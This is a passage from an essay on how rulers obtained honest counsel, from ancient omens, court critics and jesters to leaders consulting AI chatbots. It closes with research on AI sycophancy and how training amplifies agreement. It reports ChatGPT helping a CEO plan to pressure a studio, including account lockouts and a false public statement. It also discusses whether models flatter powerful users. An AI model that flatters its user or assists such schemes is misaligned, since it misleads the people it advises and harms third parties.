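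This made the omen impossible to refute. If disaster followed, the eclipse had foretold it, and if nothing happened, the ruler's virtue was the explanation. An astronomer who predicted an eclipse for 14:00 was clearly wrong if it had not happened by 15:00. His forecast also could not affect the eclipse, whereas a ruler might respond to an omen by pardoning prisoners or arresting his enemies, which could change what happened next. This made the omen as hard to test as those that Assyrian rituals were meant to avert.

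Chinese historians also allowed a long time for omens to come true. One connected solar eclipses in April 368 and August 370 with the fall of a ruler in January 372. If some disaster strikes a court in three years out of ten, an omen that has four years to come true will succeed by chance about 76 per cent of the time, almost as often as the skilled adviser in the earlier example.

The records were biased toward successful forecasts. The sixth-century historian Wei Shou explained that he had kept the omens that events confirmed and removed those without clear confirmation. A reader of his history would see many successes but could not count the failures. The rules of interpretation were also loose. Morgan found that when Li Chunfeng added his own readings to older eclipse records, none of those readings matched the exact formulas in his omen handbook.

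A ruler who wanted to score political forecasts would have needed many clear predictions with dates, written down in advance. An adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least eight out of ten forecasts right, compared with only 5 per cent for someone who tosses a coin. But if twenty advisers at a court all toss coins, the chance that at least one of them gets eight or more right is also about two in three, and the ruler may promote him. Astronomers could test a method on dozens of eclipses, including past ones, but a king who fought one war a year would have needed a decade to collect ten results, and his adviser might not have served that long.

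A ruler who couldn't check whether an interpretation was right could still refuse to act on it. After the eclipse of August 221, officials asked Emperor Wen of Wei to dismiss one of his three highest ministers. He answered that such signs were a reprimand to the head of state. He ordered his officials to stop impeaching the three ministers over unusual events in the sky, but his observatory continued to time eclipses.

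## Could rulers make it safe to bring bad news?

Rulers could make it safer to bring bad news, but usually only while they were willing to hear it. Chinese emperors appointed officials whose duty was to criticise them, but even the most famous of these critics lost his emperor's favour, though only after the critic had died. Rulers also punished failed forecasts and banned awkward ones, with little sign that this improved the advice they received.

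### Micaiah and the four hundred prophets

In the First Book of Kings (chapter 22), King Ahab of Israel wants to take the town of Ramoth-gilead from the Arameans. He asks about four hundred prophets whether to attack, and they all say yes. His ally Jehoshaphat, king of Judah, asks whether there is another prophet they could ask. Ahab says there is one more, Micaiah, but that he hates him because Micaiah never prophesies anything good about him.

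The messenger who fetches Micaiah tells him what the others have said and urges him to agree. At first Micaiah does, and tells Ahab to go and win. Ahab doesn't believe him and demands the truth. Micaiah then says that he has seen Israel scattered on the hills like sheep without a shepherd, and that God has put a lying spirit in the mouths of the other prophets. One of them hits him in the face. Ahab sends Micaiah to prison on bread and water until the army returns. Ahab then goes into battle in disguise and dies from a stray arrow.

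Ahab sent for Micaiah, a known critic, though only because his ally insisted, and he noticed when Micaiah was merely repeating the majority view. But he expected bad news from Micaiah whatever the facts were, so he could easily dismiss it. His disguise in the battle suggests that he half believed the warning anyway. He also punished Micaiah before anyone could know whether the forecast was right, and four hundred other prophets saw that a frank answer could be punished.

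As told, the story is a legend. An Assyrian inscription confirms that Ahab led an army in 853 BC, but he was fighting Assyria alongside the Arameans of Damascus. The book of Kings was edited centuries later, and some historians think the story was originally about a different king.

### Officials with a duty to criticise

Chinese emperors tried to solve Micaiah's problem by giving some officials the duty of formally criticizing the ruler, a practice called remonstrance. The Tang dynasty (618–907) had counsellors of remonstrance, and around 1020 the Song dynasty set up a separate Remonstrance Bureau, which checked documents passing between the emperor and his government. The censorate, which dates to the third century BC, mainly investigated officials, but *The Qing Censorate* describes remonstrance as one of the censors' two traditional tasks, along with impeachment.

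A censor who attacked a powerful man still needed protection from above. In 1624 the censor Yang Lian accused the eunuch Wei Zhongxian, who dominated the Ming court, of twenty-four crimes. Yang died under torture in prison the following year. In 1688, under the Qing dynasty, the censor Guo Xiu brought down the senior minister Mingju and came to no harm, after the emperor had signalled that he would welcome such an attack. Guo may have believed his accusation, but the emperor learned little from it about what his officials would dare to say without encouragement.

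According to the South China Morning Post, most emperors ignored or punished remonstrance, and many of the officials whose job was to remonstrate chose to stay silent. This is a generalisation rather than a count, but it explains why Chinese writers gave so much attention to the great exception, Emperor Taizong of Tang, who reigned from 626 to 649.

### Wei Zheng and Emperor Taizong

Wei Zheng first served Taizong's elder brother, the crown prince, and urged him to kill Taizong. In 626 Taizong killed the crown prince instead and demanded an explanation from Wei, who replied that the prince would have escaped this disaster if he had listened. Taizong now had good evidence that Wei would speak plainly to a man who could execute him, and made him a counsellor of remonstrance.

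Some of Wei's advice clearly helped. In 627 Taizong heard that Feng Ang, a chieftain in the far south, had rebelled, and he wanted to send an army. Wei pointed out that Feng had never left his own territory and was probably afraid. Taizong sent an envoy instead, Feng submitted, and the emperor said this had worked better than 100,000 soldiers. In 632 Taizong wanted to hold a grand sacrifice at Mount Tai to celebrate his achievements. Wei agreed that the achievements were real, but said the population had not recovered from civil war, the granaries were empty, and the foreign chiefs in the procession would see how weak the country was. Floods along the Yellow River also helped persuade Taizong to give up the plan.

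Wei's safety depended on Taizong's temper. In a well-known story, Taizong came back from court shouting that he would kill that "farmer" for insulting him in public. His wife, Empress Zhangsun, put on her formal robes and congratulated him, saying that only an able emperor could have such an honest minister. Taizong calmed down. Whether or not she did this, the story shows that later writers thought the emperor's goodwill, rather than Wei's official post, protected him.

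Taizong could also reward criticism without acting on it. McMullen (2013), in *The Big Cats Will Play*, says he typically thanked the critic, gave him a present and ignored his advice. In 631, for example, the adviser Yao Silian objected to the refurbishment of a summer palace. Taizong gave him a gift and went ahead with the work. He cancelled building work at Luoyang, the eastern capital, after one protest in 630 and another in 631, then ordered a palace craftsman to carry it out. Critics can also do little if they hear of a plan only after the ruler has settled on it. McMullen thinks Taizong probably made many such decisions deep inside the palace, among relatives, women and eunuchs, and defended them to his officials afterwards.

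Taizong also listened less as he grew more secure. The main collection of his discussions with his officials records eighty-six occasions when he addressed them as a group. Nearly a quarter date from the first two years of his reign, only ten from after 642, and none from after 645. In 640 he ordered a summer palace that required, by one account, 1.9 million conscripted labourers. When he visited the next year, he found it hot and full of poisonous snakes and had it pulled down. No record of a protest survives, and the collection does not mention the episode.

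The scholar Wu Jing compiled the collection in 729, eighty years after Taizong's death, from records kept by Taizong's own advisers. These men wanted emperors to listen to scholars, so they had reason to make Taizong look more open than he was. Their account of his declining openness is more believable because it makes him look worse. Wei told Taizong in 638 that the emperor no longer welcomed criticism as he once had.

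When Wei died in 643, Taizong said he had lost a mirror in which he could see his faults. He wrote the inscription for Wei's memorial stone and promised a daughter to Wei's son. Later that year the crown prince and the general Hou Junji were caught plotting a coup. Wei had recommended Hou for high office, and Taizong began to suspect Wei of having built a faction. He also learned that Wei had kept copies of his criticisms and shown them to a court historian. Taizong cancelled the marriage and had the stone knocked down. In 645, after a failed invasion of the Korean kingdom of Goguryeo, he said that Wei would have stopped him, and he had the stone put back up.

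In 644 Taizong asked his ministers to name his faults, and several of them said that he had none. Liu Ji answered that when the emperor disliked a written criticism, he cross-examined its author until the man withdrew in shame, and that this did not encourage others to speak. In January 646 Taizong ordered Liu to kill himself. The charge was that Liu planned to seize power after the emperor's death, so we cannot say that he died for his frankness, but his death is unlikely to have encouraged other ministers to be frank.

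### The historians of Joseon

Under Korea's Joseon dynasty (1392–1910), historians attended the king's meetings and wrote down what happened. After a king died, a special office compiled the annals of his reign from their drafts and other documents. According to the National Library of Korea's *Documents of the Joseon Royal Family*, the annals cover twenty-five kings and fill 888 books. The king was not supposed to read the drafts, so a historian could record his mistakes without having to confront him about them.

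Some kings disliked having historians record what they did. In 1404 King Taejong fell from his horse while hunting and told his attendants not to let the historian know. The annals record both the fall and the order. In 1431 his son Sejong asked to read the annals of Taejong's reign. His ministers objected that later kings would do the same and historians would become afraid to write the truth, so Sejong dropped the request. China's Taizong, by contrast, had insisted on reading the record of his own reign.

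The rule that kept drafts from the king failed in 1498, under King Yeonsangun, because a historian's colleagues could still read them. The historian Kim Il-son had copied into his drafts an essay by his teacher that seemed to condemn the king's great-grandfather for usurping the throne. Yi Geukdon, a senior official working on the annals, came across the passage. He already resented Kim for recording some of his misconduct. When the king heard about the essay, he demanded to see the passages and had Kim executed.

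Kang, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *An Annotated Translation of Daily Records of King Yeonsangun, Chapter One*, explain that many entries for the king's reign are short because so much material disappeared when he persecuted scholars and historians. His opponents deposed him in 1506, and the compilers finished his record under his successor three years later. By then he was dead and the compilers were hostile to him rather than afraid of him, and modern historians suspect that they exaggerated his violence.

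Even when it worked, the system did little to improve advice directly, because a king could not learn from criticism he was forbidden to read. He might behave better because he knew later generations would read it, and an official who spoke up could expect some credit from them. But the historian's presence made it harder to raise a delicate subject in confidence.

### Licensed jesters

The Garden of Forking Paths' *Why We Need Fools* presents the European court jester as someone who could tell a king what his courtiers were afraid to say. In its best-known example, England destroyed the French fleet at Sluys in 1340, and only the jester was brave enough to tell the French king. The jester called the English cowards because, unlike the French, they would not jump into the sea. The article gives no source for the joke. Even if it is genuine, the jester only delivered news that the king was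 certain to hear soon.

The same article calls George Buchanan a jester, but he was a distinguished scholar and tutor to the young James VI of Scotland. Popular booklets later turned him into a fool. In the article's story, he tricked James into signing away his throne for fifteen days, to teach him to read documents before signing them. The claim that Richard Tarlton told Elizabeth I more of her faults than most of her chaplains did is better evidence, but it dates from 1662, more than seventy years after Tarlton died.

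In a letter of July 1535, Eustace Chapuys, the Holy Roman Emperor's ambassador in London, reported that Henry VIII had nearly killed his own fool for speaking well of Catherine of Aragon, the wife he had put aside, and insulting her replacement, Anne Boleyn. The fool had to leave court and hide. Chapuys was Catherine's ally and may have embellished the story, but it suggests that a jester's licence did not cover the subjects the king cared about most.

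### What to tell a prince about flatterers

Plutarch, a Greek philosopher writing around AD 100, thought the real danger was the flatterer who passed for a friend. Writing in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the literary scholar Cynthia Nazarian notes his warning that such a man also draws his victim away from true friends. In *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*, Plutarch proposed testing a companion by praising something, later pretending to have changed your mind, and seeing whether he changes his too. A friend will sometimes disagree, because he has tastes of his own.

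Plutarch also knew that a flatterer could imitate frankness. Such a man scolds his patron for a badly cut beard but says nothing about how the patron treats his parents. In one of Plutarch's stories, a senator told the emperor Tiberius that free men must speak openly, then accused him of neglecting his health by working day and night for Rome. A ruler who rewarded advisers for how much they criticized him would get a lot of trivial complaints and disguised praise.

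Erasmus wrote *The Education of a Christian Prince* for the future emperor Charles V. Since nobody can choose a hereditary ruler for his wisdom, Erasmus put most of his hope in the prince's tutor, who could shape him before the flatterers arrived. He also wanted flatterers punished, comparing them to people who tamper with the coinage, and, according to Genealogies of Modernity, even considered the death penalty. But the prince would presumably decide who counted as a flatterer, and if he were under a flatterer's influence, he might well condemn an honest man. Erasmus himself had published a long speech in praise of Charles's father and defended it as a way to show a ruler what he ought to be.

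Francis Bacon's essay "Of Counsel", which he enlarged in 1625 after serving as James I's lord chancellor, is more about how to run a meeting. Bacon says a king should hide his own preference, or his counsellors will "sing him a song of placebo", the Latin for "I shall please". He should ask for opinions separately and together, because men speak more freely in private and more carefully in company. He should mostly hear junior men alone and senior men in the group. Bacon also recommended books, because their authors are dead and have nothing to fear. His rules are easy for a ruler to follow and remove some of the pressure to agree, but they do not help an adviser who already knows what the king wants.

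In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli says a prince should choose a few wise men and let only them tell him the truth, and only about what he asks. The prince should ask them about everything, listen patiently, show anger if anyone holds back, and then decide alone and stick to the decision. Machiavelli rejects letting everyone speak freely because people would then respect the prince less. He also rejects consulting nobody, and gives the example of the emperor Maximilian I, who kept his plans secret until he began to carry them out, then dropped them as soon as the people around him objected. The weakness of Machiavelli's method is that an adviser who speaks only when asked cannot easily warn of a danger the prince has not thought of, whereas Wei Zheng gave much of his best advice unasked.

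Machiavelli adds that a prince who is not wise himself cannot be well advised. If he has several advisers, they will disagree, each will think of his own interests, and the prince will not know how to correct or reconcile them. The one exception is a prince who happens to hand everything to a single very able man, but that man will soon take the state from him.

Liu Shan, who became ruler of the Chinese state of Shu in 223 at the age of sixteen, is a good test because later Chinese writers made him a byword for incompetence. His father left him an exceptional chief minister, Zhuge Liang, who ran the government until he died in 234. Zhuge's campaigns in the north failed, but he governed well and never tried to take the throne. Liu Shan later came to rely on a eunuch, Huang Hao. In 263 a general warned that the neighbouring state of Wei was preparing to invade, which it did later that year,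 conquering Shu. According to the official history, Huang had consulted shamans, who said that the enemy would not come, and he persuaded Liu Shan to shelve the warning without telling the other ministers.

Machiavelli's claim is therefore too strong, since an unwise ruler could have good advice for eleven years without losing his throne to his adviser. But Liu Shan had inherited Zhuge and could not find another like him. Taizong's reign also supports Machiavelli, because the same critics achieved less once the emperor was less willing to listen. Still, the claim is worth testing only if we can judge a ruler's wisdom separately from the advice he took, since otherwise we would count every well-advised prince as wise.

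### Punishing failed forecasts

A ruler who could not reward honesty might at least punish mistakes. Herodotus describes Scythian kings, who ruled north of the Black Sea, doing this (*Histories* 4.68–69). When a king fell ill, three diviners would usually accuse a man of causing the illness by swearing a false oath. If the man denied it, the king called in six more diviners. If they confirmed the charge, the man was beheaded and the first three shared his property. If the six cleared him, more diviners were called in, and if most of these also cleared him, the king had the first three burned alive in a cart full of brushwood.

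This was a harsh penalty for disagreeing with other diviners, and nobody checked whether the oath was false. A diviner was safest accusing someone his colleagues would also be glad to condemn.

Punishment can distort forecasts even when events show who was right. Suppose an astrologer gets ten lashes if a disaster arrives without warning, and one if he predicts a disaster that never comes. He can expect the fewest lashes if he raises the alarm whenever he thinks the chance of disaster is above one in eleven. If the king swaps the penalties, the astrologer should keep quiet until the chance is above ten in eleven. Equal penalties would remove this bias, but severe ones would still encourage forecasts too vague to be proved wrong.

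Sennacherib's reported threat was better targeted, because scholars would be punished for hiding a bad sign rather than for being wrong. If Bel-ushezib's account is true, it is the best evidence here that a penalty improved advice.

### Banning forecasts

Roman governments often expelled astrologers. In 139 BC, according to the ancient texts in *Babylonian and Persian wisdom* (2024), a magistrate named Hispalus gave them ten days to leave Rome and Italy. He claimed to be protecting their customers, saying that astrologers upset foolish people and profited from lies.

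Emperors had more personal reasons. In AD 11 Augustus, who was in his seventies, forbade seers to prophesy to anyone alone, or about death even with others present. Cassius Dio adds (*Roman History* 56.25) that Augustus cared so little about such things in his own case that he published the positions of the stars at his birth. The ban on prophecies about death only removed the subject, but the rule about witnesses might have improved forecasts slightly, because it made it harder for a seer to tell each client a different story. Having witnesses also made it riskier to ask when the emperor would die.

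Five years later the young nobleman Libo Drusus killed himself while on trial for plotting against Tiberius, and his consultations with astrologers were part of the case against him. Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 57.15) records that Tiberius put foreign astrologers to death and banished citizens who had kept practising after an earlier ban. This left Tiberius with fewer independent astrologers who might have contradicted Thrasyllus, the favourite he kept.

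In 1581 the English parliament made it a crime punishable by death to use horoscopes, prophecy or magic to find out how long Elizabeth I would live or who would succeed her. She was forty-seven, with no children and no named heir. She did not object to astrology in general, and had let the astrologer John Dee choose the day of her coronation.

These rulers had reasons beyond vanity. Even a worthless forecast of a ruler's death can be dangerous, because people who believe it start looking for the next ruler, as Esarhaddon's officials may have done when a slave woman prophesied the end of his family. A ban could reduce that risk, but it did not make the remaining forecasts more accurate, and it frightened anyone with an honest reason to think the ruler was in danger.

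In 1630 Orazio Morandi, the abbot of a monastery in Rome, predicted from the stars that Pope Urban VIII would soon die. The forecast spread, and Spanish cardinals set out for Rome to elect a successor. Urban had Morandi arrested, and he died in prison that November. The following April the pope issued a bull, a formal decree, threatening death for anyone who forecast the death of a pope or his close relatives. Urban had taken such forecasts seriously. In 1628 he had shut himself in a sealed room with the philosopher Tommaso Campanella, who used lamps, perfumes and music to ward off the effects of an eclipse. Morandi was wrong, since Urban lived until 1644, but a correct forecast would have carried the same penalty under the bull.

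## Which leaders and executives ask AI for advice?

President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea, President Donald Trump of the United States and Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton, have all asked AI models questions about their work. Lee published the answer he received, and some of Kim's became public through a lawsuit, but the account of Trump's comes from unnamed officials. There is no good evidence that an AI model changed what any of the three wanted, though Kim took much of his plan for getting what he wanted from ChatGPT.

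### Lee and Gemini

On 20 October 2026 Kim Ji-yong, the first head of South Korea's new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, attended a cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee. Heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away from such meetings. The opposition objected because the agency might have to investigate the president, his party or his officials.

The next day Lee posted a reply on X headed "I asked Gemini", referring to Google's AI model. According to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026), the answer he posted was that keeping out the heads of the agency and the prosecution service would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places both bodies under the president's authority. The post also called the opposition's demand "a sophistry" and warned that it would put investigators and prosecutors "outside of democratic control". *President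 uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs* (Son, 2026) attributes these phrases to Lee, whereas Yi treats the post as Gemini's answer. Whoever wrote them, a reader could easily have mistaken a politician's accusation for a neutral finding.

Lee's opponents then asked Gemini their own questions. Kim Jae-won, a leading member of the People Power Party, asked whether the attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and got a warning that it could make them look less independent. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won shared a similar warning and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Others asked about Lee's corruption trials, which stopped when he took office. The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, reported the answer as "Of course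 they should resume."

The answers about cabinet attendance contradict each other less than the politicians implied. Lee's was mainly about whether the law allows an investigator to attend, and Kim Jae-won's was about whether the public would trust an investigator who attends less. Attendance may be lawful and still reduce trust. As Son summarises the law, the head of an agency can attend cabinet meetings and discuss matters within its remit, which makes attendance lawful but doesn't obviously make staying away unlawful.

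A model's answer depends partly on how the user words the question, so each side could find support by asking about the part of the dispute that suited it. Sennacherib's question to his diviners could have influenced their answer in a similar way, because it named the sin he suspected. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) cites two researchers, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who noted that chatbots can give different answers even to identical questions.

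Lee's office said that he had not asked AI how to govern. His spokesman, Sung Ki-hong, told reporters that "he only checked facts on laws with the AI". Sung also said that Lee had not got the argument from AI and had already made it publicly at a cabinet meeting on 13 October, according to a Korean-language report in the newspaper Segye Ilbo (박, 2026, *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐*). Lee himself said he had cited Gemini to show that his critics were wrong, not because he needed the answer.

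The dates support this part of the defence. Lee had called for such attendance since January, and Kim Ji-yong had already sat in the cabinet room the day before the post, so Gemini probably had no influence on the decision. Lee used it to justify something he had already done, much as Esarhaddon advertised his favourable omens once he was safely on the throne. Lee Jun-seok, a member of a smaller opposition party, asked why the country should not "just replace the president with Gemini", but the president does not seem to have been taking Gemini's advice.

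The claim that Lee only checked legal facts is weaker. The text of a law can establish who supervises an agency, but not whether an objection is sophistry or whether a custom is worth keeping. Lee could also have quoted the law without mentioning Gemini. Naming it made his argument look like the opinion of an outsider with no stake in the dispute. That impression lasted about two days, because his opponents could consult the same model. In contrast, a Babylonian who doubted an answer from the king's diviners usually could not put his own question to them.

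Lee's post is as reliable as an archival record because he published it under his own name. The AI answers cited by the opposition are weaker evidence. Some politicians shared theirs, but others only described them, and all had a reason to pick the answer that helped their case.

### Trump and Grok

*What Trump Has Built*, a *TIME* profile of the president (Cortellessa, 2026), reports that Elon Musk came to the Oval Office for a secret meeting in December 2025. At the meeting, Trump spent hours asking Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company, about his presidency and his legacy. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage.

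Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said were smuggling drugs when he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, the answer was that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall. The following month Trump ordered the mission to seize Maduro, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told *TIME* that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

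The passage names none of these officials. The only source for the wording of Grok's answer is one person's memory. That person described it some time between the meeting and October 2026, by which time everyone knew how the operation had ended. This evidence is about as reliable as a chronicle, and a witness who knows the outcome can easily remember a forecast as clearer than it was. Trump has not supplied the missing details. When reporters on Air Force One asked him in September 2026 about his own use of AI, he said "I use AI. Yes, I do", but declined to say how.

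Nothing published shows that Trump ordered Maduro's capture because of Grok's advice, the possibility raised in Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026). Trump asked Grok how people would react to a capture before he ordered it. But he was already using force against Venezuelan boats, and he was evidently already considering a capture when he asked, so he might have given the same order even if Grok had predicted riots.

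Even if Trump did rely on the answer, he had asked about only one consequence. The prediction that Venezuelans would be pleased did not cover who would govern the country next, how many people might die in the operation or whether it was legal. Assyrian kings had the same problem when they asked the sun god about one officer and learned nothing about the others.

The answer probably pleased Trump, but it was not necessarily sycophantic, because Maduro was widely disliked and an honest expert on Venezuela might have said much the same. To find out whether Grok was adjusting its answer to its user, someone would have had to ask the question again while posing as an opponent of the operation. Musk, whose company owns Grok and controls its default behaviour, was also at the meeting.

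### Why one correct forecast proves little

As in Morris's model, an adviser who always encourages the ruler is right whenever the plan goes well. Trump therefore could not tell from the celebrations whether Grok was a good forecaster or only an encouraging one. He could have learned the difference only if Grok had wrongly predicted that a plan would be popular, or had correctly advised him against one.

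A correct forecast is more informative if the alternative is an adviser who guesses at random. Suppose Grok was equally likely to be right 80 per cent of the time or to be tossing a coin. After one correct forecast,

chance that it is the skilled adviser = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62 per cent.

This is only a little better than the 50 per cent he started with. Ten correct forecasts in a row would raise the figure to about 99 per cent. But if all ten were predictions that his plans would go well, an adviser who always encouraged him would have the same record.

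Grok's forecast was also easy to get right. "Many Venezuelans" could mean a few thousand or most of the population, and in a country of tens of millions some people were almost certain to celebrate the fall of an unpopular ruler. Crowds in a few cities would have confirmed the forecast even if most people had stayed at home, frightened or angry. It was slightly riskier than Delphi's promise to Croesus that he would destroy a great empire, because the streets might have stayed empty.

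We also don't know how Grok's other forecasts turned out. Trump asked questions for hours, but the passage describes only one answer in detail. Officials were most likely to retell the forecast that came true before a famous military operation, much as Wei Shou kept the omens that events had confirmed.

A lucky success becomes dangerous later, as it did for Tiberius if the stories about Thrasyllus are true. A president who decides that a model is ingenious may check its next answer less carefully, even on subjects where it has no better information than he does.

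### Krafton and the $250 million bonus

The Krafton case is much better documented because it went to trial in Delaware in November 2025. The evidence included sworn testimony and more than 1,500 exhibits, among them the executives' private messages. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) decided the case, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, on 16 March 2026.

In 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio that made the underwater survival game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million at once and promised up to $250 million more, called an earnout, if the studio sold enough games. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so revenue of about $150 million would earn the full amount. The contract left the studio's two founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, in charge of operations, including decisions about when to release games.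 Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

In May 2025 the studio was preparing to release an early version of *Subnautica 2* that August. Krafton's finance team estimated the release would lead to an earnout of about $192 million, roughly twice what Krafton then thought the studio was worth to it. Kim, the chief executive, had led the purchase. He thought Krafton had overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover".

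Kim had frank advice from a human colleague, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development. She told him that the game was not in bad shape. On 2 June she warned him that dismissing the three men for misconduct would probably not free Krafton from owing the earnout, and could bring a lawsuit and damage the company's reputation.

Kim then asked ChatGPT for a way out of the earnout. He complained to Park that it was starting to answer that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel", which was also Park's answer. Kim concluded that the contract was one "under which we can only be dragged around", but he did not give up.

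At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force called Project X, which was to negotiate a deal over the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked what to do if there was no deal. ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", and Kim passed it to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy. Its summary recommended that Krafton

- present the dispute to the public as one about quality and the trust of fans, and not as a large company against a small studio;
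- take control of publishing rights and of access to the game's code, by both legal and technical means;
- prepare memoranda on the contract, log all communications and consult outsiders;
- offer key staff incentives to stay, and be ready to replace those who left;
- combine legal and financial pressure with offers of support, so that moderates at the studio would push for a compromise.

Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. On 10 June it sent the founders a legal letter demanding that they resume leading the game's development. On 12 June, without involving the studio, it posted a message on the studio's websites falsely claiming that the founders were considering an invitation to return. Kim had suggested that ChatGPT draft the message. Krafton also locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, so that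 the studio could not release *Subnautica 2*. When talks stalled in late June, Yoon told Kim that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date."

On 1 July Krafton dismissed Cleveland, McGuire and Gill, saying they meant to release the game too early. During the lawsuit it dropped this reason and argued that the founders had secretly stopped making games and that all three men had downloaded company files. Will rejected both arguments. Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles, and although the downloads were wrong, the men had made them to protect the studio's work and had not intended to deceive anyone.

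She ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She reinstated Gill as chief executive with control over the game's release, and extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, the time he had been out of his post. She did not reinstate the founders, who had already withdrawn from daily operations. She left damages for a later stage.

The parties settled before that stage produced a judgment. Holt (2026), in *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*, reported on 1 July 2026 that Gill was leaving again. By then, Krafton had publicly lost in court. Wilson, in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*, adds that the game's developers would receive much larger bonuses.

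### Did ChatGPT flatter Kim?

Kim overruled ChatGPT on the most important question, whether he could escape the earnout. He wanted to hear that he could, but the answer he reported to Park was discouraging and, as far as anyone can now tell, sound. He then asked how to put pressure on the studio, and ChatGPT helped him do it. King Ahab also ignored a warning he had asked for, but the prophet who gave it, Micaiah, would hardly have helped him plan the battle afterwards.

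Li (2026), a marketing professor at the University of Hong Kong, interprets the case differently in *AI Sycophancy*, writing that the AI gradually validated Kim's line of thinking under continued questioning. This may have happened in conversations that no longer exist, since Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the one about cancelling the earnout. But the message to Park suggests the opposite. If ChatGPT was only now "starting" to call the earnout difficult to cancel, its earlier answers may have been more hopeful, and it would then have become less agreeable as the conversation went on. The word "starting" is weak evidence, however, because the message is a translation from Korean.

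A model can help with a plan without being sycophantic, and it can correctly describe how to seize a publishing account without endorsing the seizure. But a good adviser who thought the earnout would be hard to cancel would have repeated that warning at the top of any plan for resisting it. None of the five points in the summary that Will quotes repeats it, although the advice to study the contract and consult outsiders might have led Kim back to the problem. By obliging Kim with a plan, the model may have done more harm here than it would have by praising him.

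According to Will's account, Kim had brought in his company's legal department by the end of May, before he turned to ChatGPT, and the department drafted the letter to the founders. This contradicts Li's further claim that Kim bypassed the company's lawyers. Kim had people who could read a contract. His problem was that, like the flattered chief executives in Park, Westphal and Stern's survey, he had the bad news and did not act on it.

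It is hard to say how much difference ChatGPT made. Kim was already considering dismissals when he consulted it. Yoon circulated a draft of an announcement to fans on 4 June, and Will does not date the "No-Deal" strategy, so Krafton's own staff may have thought of some of these steps first. ChatGPT did suggest the task force, and it gave Kim an organised list while Park was urging caution. Kim still needed Yoon and others to carry out the plan.

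Will ruled against Krafton on the terms of the contract, which the dismissals would have broken just as surely if a human consultant had proposed them. Kim's chats with the AI mattered mainly as evidence of what he was trying to achieve. Li presents the ruling as a case of a company losing because it trusted AI advice too readily, but the chief executive's use of AI was not the reason Krafton lost.

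### Less visible uses

The Krafton story became public through a lawsuit, so known cases may not show how often executives consult AI. Executives who ask a chatbot about a takeover do not normally publish the answer, and a company that avoids a lawsuit does not have to hand over its messages. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, by the law firm Sidley, warns that conversations with AI tools may not have the legal protection that covers a lawyer's advice, and that an opponent may be able to obtain the prompts as evidence. Executives who take the warning seriously may ask fewer such questions or keep fewer records of them.

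Some American politicians have described more ordinary uses. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama told the *Washington Post* in August 2026 that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare and Medicaid, the government health insurance programmes. Han reports that Tuberville was describing a way to study, not to ask for a decision. But what a senator learns about a programme can affect how he votes on it, and he can't easily check a summary while driving.

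Politicians can also use AI indirectly, through other people's work. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida had to defend her staff's use of AI after they accidentally left text generated by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in a summary accompanying an amendment to a defence bill. If they had edited the summary more carefully, its readers would not have known that AI had helped to write it.

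## Do AI models flatter, and do they flatter the powerful more?

AI models flatter their users. In a study published in March 2026, eleven models endorsed what users had done or meant to do 49 per cent more often than humans did. It is much less clear whether models flatter powerful users more. In two experiments, a user's claim to be an expert made little difference to how readily models agreed. There seems to be no published experiment in which the user was a president or a chief executive.

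### An adviser with nothing to lose

A ruler might hope that an AI model would tell him the truth, because it has no career, family or life to lose. Assyrian scholars, by contrast, depended on the king for their living, some had sons at the palace who were in effect hostages, and Kudurru said he had falsified a liver reading out of fear. An AI model also has no use for a seat on another company's board, which seems to have tempted some of the people who flattered American chief executives.

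*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) notes that people find it harder to be brutally honest with a powerful boss. If that is because the boss can hurt them, a model should not have this difficulty.

Some evidence supports this part of the argument. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put 42,000 factual questions to fourteen models and added the user's opinion about the answer in various wordings. The models' accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points between a version in which the user warned, "I will be evaluating your response," and one in which the user claimed to always trust AI. Asking the model not to let the user down had equally little effect.

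But wrong opinions misled the models in every version. Training can produce a flatterer even without fear.

### How training rewards agreement

Suppose raters who believe something false compare two answers, one that corrects them and one that agrees with them. If 55 raters in 100 pick the agreeable answer, the usual formula for turning choices into scores puts it about 0.2 points ahead. This is a small lead, but the provider trains the model to get high scores, and not to copy the raters' 55–45 split. In a common form of this training, the best-scoring result is

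new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(0.2/β),

where β is a number the provider chooses to control how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. With β = 0.1, a model that used to agree half the time would end up agreeing 88 per cent of the time. A slight preference among raters has become a strong habit, and the model has it before any ruler asks a question.

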